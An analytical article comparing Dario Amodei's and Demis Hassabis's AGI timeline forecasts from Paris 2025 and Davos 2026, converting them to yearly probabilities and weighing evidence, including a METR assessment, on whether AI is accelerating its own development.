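# Amodei's and Hassabis's AGI forecasts at Davos, January 2026

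## What was the "Day After AGI" session, and what had the two men forecast before it?

"The Day After AGI" was a half-hour public conversation about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will match or surpass people, and what will follow. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke on 20 January 2026 at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. Amodei expected AI of that kind within about one to a few years. Hassabis gave it about a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Both had publicly named dates before, and each was first asked whether he still stood by his.

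### The speakers and the occasion

Before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Amodei worked at two of its present competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy institute, introduced him at one of its events as a former senior research scientist at Google Brain, a research group inside Google, and a former vice president of research at OpenAI. At OpenAI he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT.

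Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded DeepMind around 2010. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Fortune (2023) reported that Google merged DeepMind with its own core AI research team in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, hoping to reach human-level AI faster.

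Both men see new models before the public does, and both sell the technology they are forecasting. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and the company was raising new money at the time. A forecast that AGI is near is useful when courting investors. This is a good reason to compare each man's forecasts over a year or more and give less weight to how sure either sounded on a given afternoon, though it doesn't make their dates wrong.

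Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated the session. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) lists it for 12:30 to 13:00. Amodei and Hassabis had last shared a stage in Paris in February 2025, in a conversation she also chaired. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, she compared moderating the two men to chairing a meeting of the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. She also said the session's title was "slightly getting ahead of ourselves", since nobody had yet established when AGI would arrive.

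### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, unlike a narrow system such as AlphaGo, which plays Go superbly but does nothing else. People disagree about exactly where the threshold lies. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum who introduced the podcast version of the session, described present systems as "jagged", meaning that they are superhuman in some areas but may forget what a user said five minutes earlier. When abilities are this uneven, two people can disagree about how far the same model is from AGI simply because they care about different weaknesses.

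An AI timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. People give timelines as a calendar year, a number of years from now, or a probability by some date. These are easy to mix up, and the difference between "2030" and "in five years" matters a good deal for Hassabis's forecasts.

The self-improvement loop is the process that both men regard as decisive for the speed of progress. AI that writes code and does AI research helps to build the next model, the next model is better at both jobs, and it helps to build the one after that. People still take part in this process today. The loop is "closed" when no person is needed in it. (Larsen explained "closing the loop" to podcast listeners in another sense, as an AI system that acts, observes the result and adjusts. That describes any AI agent doing any task. Amodei and Hassabis were talking about AI that builds AI.)

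### The Paris forecasts

The forecasts discussed at Davos dated from the week of the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in Paris in February 2025. Kevin Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026) presents transcripts of the Paris and Davos conversations side by side. In Paris the moderator began by asking for timelines and definitions together, which was sensible because a date for AGI means little without a definition of AGI.

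Amodei described a model that could do "everything a human can do" at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. He limited this to work a person can do remotely, including tasks that last "minutes, hours, days, months". He guessed that such a model, Nobel-level AI for short, would exist in 2026 or 2027.

Hassabis replied that the two of them did not disagree much, but that his own timeline was a little longer. He defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", because the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence. He gave "maybe a 50% chance in five years", which meant around the end of the decade. He said his timeline was longer because no existing system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had, or invent a game as beautiful as Go rather than just play Go well.

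These are different targets, and neither is simply the harder one. Amodei's requires a higher standard of work, since most people could not do research at the level of a Nobel laureate in even one field. But it covers "many fields", and a model could meet it while remaining bad at some things. Hassabis's definition contains the word "all", so a single missing ability disqualifies a system, however good it is at everything else. A model in 2027 could therefore meet Amodei's definition but not Hassabis's, and both forecasts could be right. News coverage tended to blur this difference. Axios (2025), which interviewed Hassabis at the summit, defined AGI as AI that does a broad range of tasks faster and better than humans, which does not require it to have every ability.

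Amodei also named the years he thought most likely without attaching a probability, while Hassabis gave both a probability and a date. A rough comparison is possible if we assume Hassabis thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, provided it had not arrived already. Even odds over five years then work out at about 13% a year and roughly one chance in three by the end of 2027, so he was far from ruling out Amodei's date. The 2027 figure would be lower if he expected the yearly chance to rise towards the end of the period.

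The gap is wider for 2030. In a statement on the summit, Anthropic said it expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's phrase for many copies of such a model working together, "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Hassabis gave AGI about a 50% chance by then. Their different definitions explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. I think the two men disagreed in early 2025 less about whether AI could surpass people by 2027 than about whether anything could plausibly delay it for much longer.

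Amodei called Hassabis's forecast "still quite aggressive", and said he would move towards it if the productivity of AI development had not jumped by the end of 2025.

### Amodei's dates, October 2024 to March 2025

In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that AI could do, that "powerful AI" could arrive "as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. He prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI", a term he dislikes. Fast Company (2024) repeated the 2026 date in its coverage of the essay.

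The essay also has the fullest account of what he was forecasting. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems or write very good novels. It could use all the tools available to a person working at a computer, and complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It would have no body, but could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams. Amodei's short version in Paris left out the copies and the speed, and extended the longest tasks from weeks to months.

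At Davos in January 2025, a year before the session with Hassabis, Amodei was vague about when AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he did not know whether it would happen in 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer" (Ars Technica, carried by Slashdot as *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*). He told CNBC it would happen in the "next two or three years", as Browne (2025) recalled two months later in *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*. That points to 2027 or the start of 2028.

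Within days he was more definite. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model that it had trained cheaply. Late that month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that this did not change the schedule, because costs had already been falling at about that rate. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". About two weeks later, in Paris, he gave the same two years for AI that works at the level of a Nobel laureate, which is a higher bar than being better than almost everyone.

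Anthropic then narrowed the window further. Anthropic (2025) submitted recommendations to the White House on 6 March, with a public summary that gave the company's expected date for powerful AI as "in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay contains no such forecast. In it, Amodei had given 2026 the previous October as the earliest plausible year and warned that powerful AI could take much longer. Anthropic left that warning out.

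Even so, Amodei's forecasts stayed close to 2026 and 2027 as those years approached, varying by a year or so between interviews. He did not push the date back each time he spoke, which counts in his favour as a forecaster in at least one respect, because it means his forecast can turn out to be wrong.

### Hassabis's dates in 2025

Hassabis's earlier forecasts are harder to interpret. When Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, suggested that AGI was a couple of years off, Hassabis answered, "I think we're probably three to five years away". Big Technology Podcast's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025) dates the episode to 22 January 2025, so he meant about 2028 to 2030. In Paris three weeks later, he forecast even odds of AGI by about 2030, at the late end of that range.

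At a briefing in DeepMind's London office, which SAN's *AI matching human intelligence 'five to ten years away'* dates to 17 March, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In under two months, the near end of his range had moved from 2028 to 2030 and the far end from 2030 to 2035. His definition had hardly changed. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* quotes him as describing a system with "all the complicated capabilities that humans can" exhibit. Browne quotes him as saying that "quite a lot of research work" remained, but he had said much the same in January, when he thought current systems were "pretty far away" from inventing a theory or a game.

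Hassabis repeated his forecast of AGI in five to ten years at the SXSW festival in London in June, according to ClickZ's *Demis Hassabis on the Frontier of Intelligence*. A photograph caption in PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* dates the appearance to 2 June. That same week, Fortune (2025) quoted him on an era of "maximum human flourishing", in which AGI would cure diseases and find new sources of energy. He thought this would "begin to happen in 2030". The remark is about AGI's consequences, but it makes little sense unless AGI arrives by about 2030.

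Only one of Hassabis's two forecasts therefore moved later. His estimate of even odds by the end of the decade did not change between Paris and Davos, but his range of "five to ten years" meant 2030 to 2035 in March 2025 and 2031 to 2036 when he repeated it at Davos in January 2026. A forecast in that form moves a year later each year it is repeated, so the passing of any particular date cannot prove it wrong.

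The two forms do not fit together well either. A 50% chance of AGI within five years puts half of the probability before the range of "five to ten years" begins. Perhaps he expected most of that half to fall very close to 2030, or perhaps "five to ten years" was just a round phrase for journalists. The probability is the better guide to his view, since he attached it to a definition and a date and was willing to have Minton Beddoes hold him to it a year later.

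## What exactly did each of them forecast at Davos?

Minton Beddoes read each man his Paris forecast, which was Nobel-level AI in 2026 or 2027 for Amodei and a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade for Hassabis. They replied in loose phrases such as "a few years", and neither named a calendar year or a probability for AGI during the session. They gave more definite figures later, in answers about jobs and chip exports.

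The wording is fairly reliable. The World Economic Forum made its transcript with speech-recognition software and warns of errors, but a separate transcript from Digital Watch agrees with it on every date. Gee tidied up the speech in his version, and one difference matters. He has Hassabis "still on the same timeline", while the other two transcripts have "the same kind of timeline".

### Amodei's answers

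Asked whether he stood by 2026 or 2027, Amodei said, "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off". This is a little short of a yes, since he allowed that he might miss by a small amount. He then described the self-improvement loop and guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. Given the uncertainty that remained, he said it was "easy to see how this could take a few years" and very hard to see how it could take longer, but he guessed that it would go faster than people imagine.

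"This" is ambiguous. He had just asked how fast the loop would close, so the few years could be the time until that happens or until Nobel-level AI exists. His last remark of the session suggests he meant Nobel-level AI. He said that how well AI systems build other AI systems would determine "whether it's a few more years until we get there" or whether the wonders and the emergency were already close.

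Amodei gave the shorter figure when Minton Beddoes asked about his forecast for entry-level jobs. He said that AI "better than humans at everything" might arrive in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that". He introduced this as something he had said before, though he hadn't said it in that session. He used the figure again while arguing for limits on chip sales to China. Just after granting that Hassabis might be right and he himself might be wrong, he said, "assume I'm right and it can be done in one to two years".

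Amodei's forecast of one to two years from 20 January 2026 gives a window of January 2027 to January 2028. His Paris window was the whole of 2026 and 2027. The end had hardly moved, but the start was a year later, which moved the midpoint from about the start of 2027 to the summer of that year. He didn't mention this small delay. Nobody brought up the test he had set himself in Paris either, a jump in the productivity of AI development by the end of 2025, though that deadline had passed three weeks earlier.

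Amodei was more guarded in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay on AI's risks that he previewed on stage and published soon afterwards. He wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out". The essay assumes "a decent chance" of the early date and "a very strong chance" that powerful AI comes within the next few years. It also says, much as he did at Davos, that if AI keeps improving exponentially, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. Amodei called that continued improvement "not certain", although the trend had held for a decade. On stage he left out this condition, so somebody who heard only the session would think him surer than he was.

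### Hassabis's answers

Hassabis answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". He then explained why coding and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science, and said that one or two ingredients might still be missing. The 50% figure was in the question, and he accepted it without repeating it, but he seems to have given it himself elsewhere that day. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an unofficial summary of an interview with Bloomberg, reports that he maintained his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

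He gave his other figure in an answer about how few economists were studying what happens after AGI. He said there was not much time even on his own timelines of "five to 10 years away", which from January 2026 means January 2031 to January 2036. An earlier answer about jobs fits this range. He expected the next five years or so to follow the normal course of a new technology, with some jobs disrupted and better ones created, and called what happens once AGI arrives "a different question".

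Within half an hour, he endorsed even odds of AGI by the end of 2030 and a range that starts in 2031. Kahn (2026) reported both figures in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* without remarking on the mismatch. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a forecaster can give a range for when something will probably happen and still think it might come sooner, but 50% is a lot of probability to place before the range starts.

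"The end of the decade" is also ambiguous. Most people would take it to mean 31 December 2029, but someone who counts decades from year one would say 31 December 2030. In Paris, Hassabis had put the 50% at "five years", or February 2030, which falls between the two. A one-year difference is small in a ten-year forecast, but by January 2026 it determined whether about four or about five years remained.

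Hassabis was no more precise in the rest of the week. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* quotes him as saying, in a conversation recorded at Davos, that AGI is five to ten years away. Later he called AI the most transformative technology in history, allowed "maybe a question mark about timelines", and asked whether it was "two years or five years". He was making a point about investment and probably wasn't giving a forecast, but a journalist who wanted a short timeline from him could have quoted that remark.

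### How far apart were the targets?

Hassabis's figures may be consistent if they refer to different targets. In Paris he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, and gave the 50% for that. At Davos he added, "I also include, by the way, for AGI, physical AI, robotics working", before he spoke of five to ten years. He gave Kantrowitz more detail. "All" included the greatest human creativity, such as coming up with general relativity or starting a new genre of art, as Picasso and Mozart did. Solving problems posed by other people would not be enough, however many. He also required physical intelligence, with the elite athletes walking around Davos as his standard. He spoke of five to ten years straight after this list.

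On this reading, Hassabis gave even odds of AGI by about 2030 and a longer timeline for a stricter version that also has a body. That fits his statements that week reasonably well, but it fits those from the previous year less well. In March 2025 he had also said five to ten years, and the definition reported then was close to the one from Paris, with no mention of robots. He probably uses both figures without checking one against the other.

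Amodei's target was narrower than it sounded. When Minton Beddoes recited his Paris forecast, she left out its limit to what a person can do remotely. Amodei did not restore the limit, and his own phrase, "better than humans at everything", would seem to include surgery and plumbing. He is clearer in his essay, where he repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI, which has no body and has to surpass a Nobel Prize winner only in "most relevant fields". In a footnote he grants that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, but says that AI is improving fairly evenly, so the differences "may not ultimately matter". They do matter under Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires every ability.

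With the additions Hassabis made that week, his target became harder than Amodei's on nearly every count. A system that could do what Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic gymnast did could also do the remote work of a Nobel laureate. The exceptions are the abilities Amodei asks for that no human has, such as running millions of copies at many times human speed. If Hassabis's AGI would also meet Amodei's definition, Hassabis must think Nobel-level AI is at least as likely as AGI by any given date, so his odds of Nobel-level AI by 2030 should be at least 50%. Neither man mentioned this, and nobody asked Hassabis for those odds, which would show how far the two men disagreed.

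The definitions may explain some of the gap in dates. The middle of Amodei's one to two years is the summer of 2027, about three and a half years before the end of 2030, when Hassabis reached even odds. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* on 13 February 2026, Patel asked Amodei whether robotics would follow quickly once Nobel-level AI existed. Amodei thought AI would transform both the design and the control of robots, and gave a rough estimate for robotics: "tack on another year or two". If Hassabis meant his even odds to cover robots as well, robotics could account for a third to a half of the gap. If he didn't, it explains none of this gap, though it would still explain part of the larger one between Amodei's dates and the range of 2031 to 2036.

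Creativity explains less of the difference between the forecasts than one might expect, because Amodei's target already includes a good deal of it. Scientists win Nobel Prizes for the kind of discovery that Hassabis says is missing, and Einstein won one. When Patel pressed him on what might go wrong, Amodei named fundamental discoveries such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, along with writing novels and planning a mission to Mars, as tasks whose results are hard to check. He was "almost certain" that AI would be able to do them anyway. Here the two men had much the same ability in mind and really did disagree about when AI would have it.

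The remaining difference is between "most" and "all", and no one can say how many years separate them. The last missing ability might come a few months after the others or take another decade.

Amodei and Hassabis talked as if they were giving competing answers to the same question. Amodei attributed their difference to "how fast you close the loop on coding" and didn't mention definitions. Hassabis brought up robotics in passing, while explaining why hardware might slow the loop down. Different definitions of AGI probably explain some of the gap between their forecasts, but both men would have said they disagreed even if they had used the same definition.

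### The forecasts as probabilities

The forecasts are easier to compare if we assume again that AGI has the same chance, *p*, of arriving each year until it arrives. This is only an illustration, and neither man reasoned this way in public. The chance that AGI has not arrived after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The end of 2030 is almost exactly five years from January 2026, so even odds of AGI by then mean that (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.5, which makes *p* about 13%. The chance of AGI is then 24% within two years and 75% within ten.

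On these numbers, Hassabis's range of five to ten years holds only about a quarter of the probability, and another quarter comes after it.

By the same calculation, the even odds over five years that Hassabis gave in Paris also came to 13% a year. Eleven months then passed without AGI. If nothing else had changed, his chance of AGI by early 2030 should have fallen to about 43%, because nearly one of the five years was gone. His answer at Davos can be read in two ways. If he still gave 50% for early 2030, he had become slightly more optimistic. If by "the end of the decade" he now meant the end of 2030, he had moved the date later by most of a year and his optimism was unchanged.

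Amodei gave no probabilities on stage, but he gave several in his interview with Patel. He put the chance of his "country of geniuses" arriving within ten years at 90%. He attributed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty to disasters that would delay everyone, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and the other 5% to tasks whose results are hard to check. Later in the interview, he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing".

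The table turns these statements into yearly chances in the same way. It counts from January 2026 for Hassabis and from February for Amodei.

| Forecast | Chance per year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: 50% by the end of 2030 | 13% | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| Hassabis: 50% by the end of 2029 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| Amodei: 50% within three years | 21% | 37% | 69% | 90% |
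| Amodei: 50% within two years | 29% | 50% | 82% | 97% |

Amodei's numbers are roughly consistent with one another. If the chance is the same each year, a 50% chance within three years implies a 90% chance within ten, the first figure he gave Patel. A 50% chance within two years implies 97% within ten, which is between the 95% and 99% he gave later.

The gap between the two forecasts depends heavily on how one reads their vaguer phrases. If Hassabis meant the end of 2029 and Amodei meant three years, Hassabis's forecast implies a 29% chance of arrival within the next two years and Amodei's implies 37%, a gap of eight percentage points. With the other pair of readings, the gap is 26 points. Either way, Hassabis's forecast leaves a substantial chance that AGI arrives on something like Amodei's schedule, and Amodei's leaves a substantial chance that Nobel-level AI takes longer than three years.

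Amodei's 50/50 hunch about two or three years leaves between a third and a half of the probability beyond that point, but he did not always talk as if he believed this. Later in the interview, while explaining why he expected AI companies to earn trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, he described a slow case in which the country of geniuses arrives in 2028. He said three years was about the end of what he found plausible. He also said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by "a year or two" from his original guess of 2026 or 2027, which stretches to 2029.

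Patel thought Anthropic's spending was a better guide to Amodei's confidence. He argued that if a country of geniuses was one to three years off, the company should be buying far more computing power than it was. Amodei answered that being wrong by a year could ruin the company, for instance if it paid to run the geniuses from mid-2027 and they arrived in mid-2028. He attributed most of his caution to revenue, which might lag behind the technology by a year or several. That is a fair answer, because a company can be right about the technology and still go bankrupt. Someone who believed the 50% and not the "very hard to see" would also act this way.

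The table's weak point is that it assumes the same chance of AGI every year, which fits neither man's view. Amodei expects the self-improvement loop to speed up progress over the next few years, so he would probably put more of the probability in those years and less in the 2030s. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that today's systems were "nowhere near" the creativity he had in mind and that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs. On that view, 2026 and 2027 should each get much less than 13%, and the years around 2030 much more. Most of the first 50% would then fall in 2029 and 2030, which would make his even odds more consistent with his five to ten years. His forecast for the next two years would also be further from Amodei's than the table shows.

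## Why did Amodei expect human-surpassing AI within a few years?

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had improved steadily for about ten years, and he expected this trend to continue until AI surpassed humans within a few more. He also thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, which would bring the date closer. The trend alone would support a forecast of a few years, but his forecast of one to two years also depends on this speedup. By the end of 2026, there was a good deal of evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development.

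### The trend

Amodei made his case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on his website on 26 January 2026, six days after the Davos session. The essay is 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*), but only a few paragraphs deal with timing.

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, which he and his co-founders at Anthropic were among the first to document. When developers add computing power and training tasks, models improve predictably on nearly every mental skill that anyone can test. Amodei wrote that this underlying improvement stays smooth, even though people keep deciding that AI has hit a wall or that some breakthrough will change everything. Three years earlier, models had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, but by the time he wrote, they were starting to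 make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics.

He told Patel that he expected this to continue because of an argument he had made in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had argued that clever methods matter little compared with a few basic inputs, mainly computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a training goal that a model can keep getting better at. Developers first saw the pattern in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Amodei said they now also see it in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For example, companies have reported that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points.

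That relationship also means that a steady rise needs inputs that keep doubling, so it can last only as long as the supply of chips, money and better algorithms keeps up. The curve also doesn't show which score corresponds to a Nobel laureate's ability. Amodei instead compared models to people, saying they had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work.

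Amodei has a decent record with this kind of forecast. Three years earlier, he had told Patel that by now it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true. But Patel had privately expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work, and it hadn't. Nobel-level AI could easily follow the same pattern, arriving when Amodei predicts but without the effects people expect from it.

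### The self-improvement loop

At Davos, Amodei described a loop in which models that are good at both coding and AI research help build their successors, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. He thought models were nearly good enough at coding to start this loop, because some of Anthropic's engineers had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. Models were further behind in AI research.

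Amodei wrote in his essay that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so "already substantially accelerating" the company's work on new models. He thought this feedback loop might be one to two years from the point where one generation of AI "autonomously builds the next". That means January 2027 to January 2028, the same window he gave for powerful AI. He didn't explain why the two dates coincide. Perhaps he regards AI research as one more field in which a model must match a Nobel laureate, and expects the other fields to follow quickly. Hassabis thought that closing the loop might itself require AGI in some fields. If so, the loop could not be what produces AGI in those fields.

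### Amdahl's law

Amodei conceded that AI can't speed up every part of the loop. He named chips, chip manufacturing, and training time. A training run that takes two months on the available chips will still take two months even if the engineers prepare it in a day.

Computer scientists know this problem as Amdahl's law, and Amodei mentioned it by name to Patel. If a share *p* of a job gets *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

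speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a company needs 100 days to build a new model, and AI does 60 days' worth of that work ten times faster. Those 60 days shrink to 6, so the whole job takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the other 40 days would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.5 times. After the first improvement, those 40 days already make up 87% of the total, so a better coding model would hardly help.

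Extending AI to more of the job helps much more. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster, and the maximum possible speed-up rises to 10 times. This is why Amodei told Patel that a company has to remove whatever keeps it from closing the loop, and called doing so one of Anthropic's biggest priorities.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering at an AI company 1.6 times faster, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, new algorithms also need computing power for experiments, and progress also comes from larger training runs and more data. In the formula, these speedups correspond to a *p* of about 35% to 45%.

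The formula leaves out several things, most of which support Amodei's forecast. It gives the time needed for each new model but not how much better that model is, and AI researchers might make each step larger as well as quicker. It also treats *p* as fixed, although each generation can take over tasks that the last one couldn't do.

Another gap is that people change what they do when part of their work takes less time. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that faster coding could raise the total output of code only to a limit if the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck. If coding had been half the job, output could at most have doubled. So either the rest of the job got faster too, or engineers were producing code that nobody would have bothered to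 write before. Some of the code was certainly of the second kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors in April 2026, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

Amodei's argument is weaker because it omits two problems. First, doing some work faster can create more work that is slow to do. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. Second, good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new speed.

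### The test Amodei set in Paris

In February 2025, Minton Beddoes asked both men what to look for over the next year. Amodei chose coding and AI research. He said his dates would be on track if, by the end of 2025, AI was raising the "total factor productivity of producing AI systems" by 50% or even doubling it. If the rise was "a lot slower than that", he would "definitely shift" towards thinking that Hassabis had a substantial chance of being right, according to the transcript Gee published.

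Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined. A company that builds models twice as fast because it has twice as many staff and chips has not raised it. The measure is demanding and sensible because it separates AI's contribution from the effect of spending more on staff and chips.

Amodei gave the result himself a year later, when he told Patel in February 2026 that coding models provided "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up". He said it had been about 5% six months earlier, too little to matter. If the speedup grew steadily over those six months, it was about 12% to 16% at the end of 2025, at most a third of the lowest rise that would have supported his forecast dates.

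By his own standard, he failed the test by a wide margin and should have moved his forecast towards Hassabis's. He moved it very little. At Davos he said Hassabis might be right, but he kept to one to two years. His essay's phrase "substantially accelerating" is also hard to reconcile with what he told Patel less than three weeks later, that AI was only now becoming "one of several factors that kind of matters".

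Amodei's view has some support. The speed-up grew quickly, from 5% to between 15% and 20% in six months, and another six months of growth at the same multiple would have brought it to between 45% and 80% by August 2026. Amodei described a snowball that grows from 10% to 20%, 25% and 40%. Someone who already believed this could argue that the test merely came too early, but people set tests in advance to rule out that kind of explanation afterwards.

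Patel doubted that even the 15% to 20% gain was real. He cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers worked on software they knew well. They felt more productive with AI, but their output fell by about 20%. Amodei replied that the gain within Anthropic was "really unambiguous", because a company under such commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. This isn't a strong answer, since the developers in the study were also sure they had gained. He gave better evidence when he pointed to the new models that Anthropic released every few months, although extra staff and chips also help to produce those.

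Patel also asked why no company had kept a lead, if the best coding model helps its owner build the next one. Amodei said that the advantage had been too small to notice at 5% but was now growing. He added that some competitors used Anthropic's models too.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic published much more data later in 2026. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also said the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

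Polls like this are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on an earlier staff survey, and concluded that the survey results showed little about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Speeding up training code is a real part of AI research, but it is a part where a program can measure success exactly.

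Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

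The work left to people is mostly judging which problem to work on, which result to trust, and when to give up. Anthropic tested part of this judgement using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether a model's suggested next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong, these figures show that Claude's judgement is improving but not that it is better than a researcher's.

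Anthropic argued that AI's remaining weakness in research judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could still speed up most of the work despite this weakness.

### METR's estimate

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the gain extended to less clearly defined work. AP (2026)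 reported the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index combines many benchmark results into one score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

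Faster progress doesn't by itself show that the loop is working. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the first jump in late 2025. But it guessed AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

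Readers can't check this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models and could disclose that redactions had been made, so there is no obvious reason to think it exaggerated. The public part of the case still rests on one index, calculated from benchmarks on which Anthropic's models have little room left to improve.

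Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so METR's result was well above at least one careful forecast.

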